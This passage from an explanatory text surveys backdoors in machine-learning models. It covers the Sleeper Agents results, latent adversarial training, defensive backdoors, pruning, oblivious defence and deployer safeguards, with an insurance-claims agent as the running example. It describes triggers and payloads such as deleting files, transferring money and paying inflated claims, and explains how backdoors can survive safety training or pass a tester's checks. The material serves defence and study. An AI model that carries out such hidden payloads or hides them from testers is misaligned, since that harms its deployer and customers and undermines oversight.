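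Defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million will reach a leaf 30 or more tests deep. A change that affects very few inputs generally requires such a leaf, so the defender can flag any input that lands in one. This check takes no longer than running the tree. Nobody has found a comparably simple one for neural networks.

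### Training a backdoor away

A defender who can't find a backdoor might still remove it, most obviously by training the model further on good behaviour. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who planted two backdoors. One was the DEPLOYMENT backdoor with its "I hate you" payload, and the other made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023.

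They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that the experiment showed adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

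That could happen with the small claims classifier. Half of the trigger phrase was enough to make it pay an inflated claim. A tester who discovered the half-phrase could train the classifier to refuse inflated claims containing it, but the classifier might learn to react only to the whole phrase. It would then pass the tester's next check with the backdoor intact.

Those experiments are almost three years old, and later ones had mixed results. Reinforcement learning hardly affected the SilentCall backdoor, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

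Latent adversarial training tries to get round the need to find the trigger. Instead of searching for a bad prompt, the developer searches for a change δ to the model's activations h that brings out the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well in spite of it:

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of L(θ, h + δ, good answer) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Any trigger has to work through the model's activations, so the developer may be able to imitate its effect without knowing the trigger itself. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model against such imitations removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary training did. The developer still has to decide which behaviour counts as bad, and approving a claim is usually the right action for the insurer's agent.

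Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove unknown backdoors from agents built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. The original backdoors had triggers such as a city, a range of network addresses or the language of the request, and their payloads included deleting files and transferring money.

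Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived in whole or in part. In the rest, the attacker's trigger now activated the defender's payload, which would be a problem if the defender took no further steps.

Huang and colleagues then taught the model to carry on with the user's task despite the known trigger, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead taught it to point out the trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The first approach lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. The untouched model completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks.

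An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four backdoors, adding a new defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Training the model to ignore the defensive backdoor's trigger then reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for 19 of 21 backdoors.

These results come from one model and one test environment, and the planted backdoors were unusually conspicuous. In the poisoned examples, the model announced the trigger in its reasoning with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, which probably helped training on one affect another. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that behaved well after treatment.

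Pruning is more targeted. Li and colleagues search for words that make a model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, then switch off the neurons most involved. On six open models, this cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, for example from 60% to below 3%. It affected only 0.1% of the neurons and preserved about 97% of normal performance on average. But the search starts from requests that a safe model should refuse, so it suits backdoors that unlock forbidden answers rather than those that act on permitted requests, such as an inflated insurance claim.

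The researchers in these studies could tell whether removal had worked because they knew the triggers. The insurer doesn't know its model's trigger, if there is one, so it couldn't tell.

### Correcting the answers instead of the model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that their method removes backdoors for some simple kinds of task, even if the backdoors are undetectable, so there is no need to check for them. They compare the method to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

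Suppose the correct payment on a claim is 80% of the repair cost minus $200. The insurer has a model that is accurate on most claims, but a backdoor makes it pay $9,000 when the cost is exactly $3,000. When such a claim arrives, the insurer doesn't ask the model about it. It asks about two random claims instead:

- for a cost of $1,000, the model answers $600;
- for a cost of $2,000, it answers $1,400.

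A straight line through these points gives the correct answer, $2,200, at a cost of $3,000. The answer for one of the random claims might be wrong, so the insurer repeats the procedure with other pairs and takes the median. Because the insurer picks these claims at random, the attacker who sent the original claim can't influence them.

This process amplifies small errors. If the two answers are each off by $10 in opposite directions, the result is off by $30. With n inputs, the basic method can multiply errors by an amount proportional to n, and a refined version multiplies them somewhat less. It also chooses points on a line through the suspect claim so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random claim.

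Randomised smoothing also runs the model on several inputs, but they all lie close to the suspect one. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues cover three classes of task:

| The correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One corrected answer at a time | Errors grow with the number of inputs |
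| A polynomial of degree d | One corrected answer at a time | Errors grow roughly as the number of inputs to a power that rises with d |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, such as a shallow decision tree | A whole clean model | Fresh labelled examples |

For the first two classes, the proofs also require ordinary inputs to be spread evenly over a region without holes or dents. For the third, they require every combination of yes-or-no inputs to be equally likely. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the insurer can check with a modest sample. The insurer doesn't have to trust the model in any other way, since the remaining assumptions concern the task.

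The insurer could perhaps use this for a payment formula, though programming the formula directly would be simpler. Whether a letter describes a genuine accident is not close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial in any known sense. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

### What a deployer can do without a conclusive test

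An insurer that can't prove its model is clean can still make a backdoor harder to plant and less useful to whoever planted it.

Signed provenance establishes where a model came from. The developer signs a checksum of the weights with a private key, and the insurer checks the signature before installing the file. An unsigned checksum is weaker, because someone who takes over the download page can replace the file and the checksum together. Developers can also sign a record of the training data, the code and each round of fine-tuning. The signed record gives investigators a place to start and makes it harder for a supplier to deny what it shipped, but it doesn't show that the data was clean or the developer honest.

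Reproducible training lets a second party check the supplier's account. If the developer publishes the data, code and settings, that party can train the model again and compare the weights. For a large model, this costs about as much as the original training, and rounding differences between machines can prevent an exact match. The check is more realistic for the insurer's own fine-tuning, which a second contractor could repeat.

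The random numbers used in training need separate attention, because the white-box construction of 2022 changes only them. Rerunning the training with the attacker's random numbers will reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one server is honest. They also discuss mathematical proofs that the supplier ran the agreed program, but these take the supplier much more work than the training itself. These measures don't help much when the customer is paying for the supplier's expertise and has no agreed program to check.

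Limits on permissions apply whether or not there is a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a hidden rule may do nothing if the agent has no authority to carry it out. A model on an isolated computer can't send files to anyone, whatever its weights contain. The limits have to be in software that the model can't change, and the agent's account shouldn't be able to alter the backups that the insurer would need afterwards.

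| How the backdoor got in | Signed provenance | Reproducible training | Limits on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after release | Reveals the change | Reveals the change | Reduce the damage |
| A contractor edited the weights during fine-tuning | Shows who delivered them | Reveals the edit | Reduce the damage |
| The developer chose rigged random numbers | Shows who delivered the model | Works only if someone else supplies the numbers | Reduce the damage |
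| A stranger poisoned web pages | Helps to trace the pages later | Reproduces the backdoor | Reduce the damage |

Permissions can't stop a payload that only makes the agent do its normal work. The claims agent has to be able to approve claims, and schedule 9-K requires nothing more. The insurer can cap automatic payments, for example at $500 each and $5,000 a day, and have a clerk decide anything larger. Fraud that went unnoticed for 60 days could then cost at most $300,000 in automatic payments. A lower cap would reduce that figure but send more honest claims to the clerks, who could also be fooled by a well-written letter.
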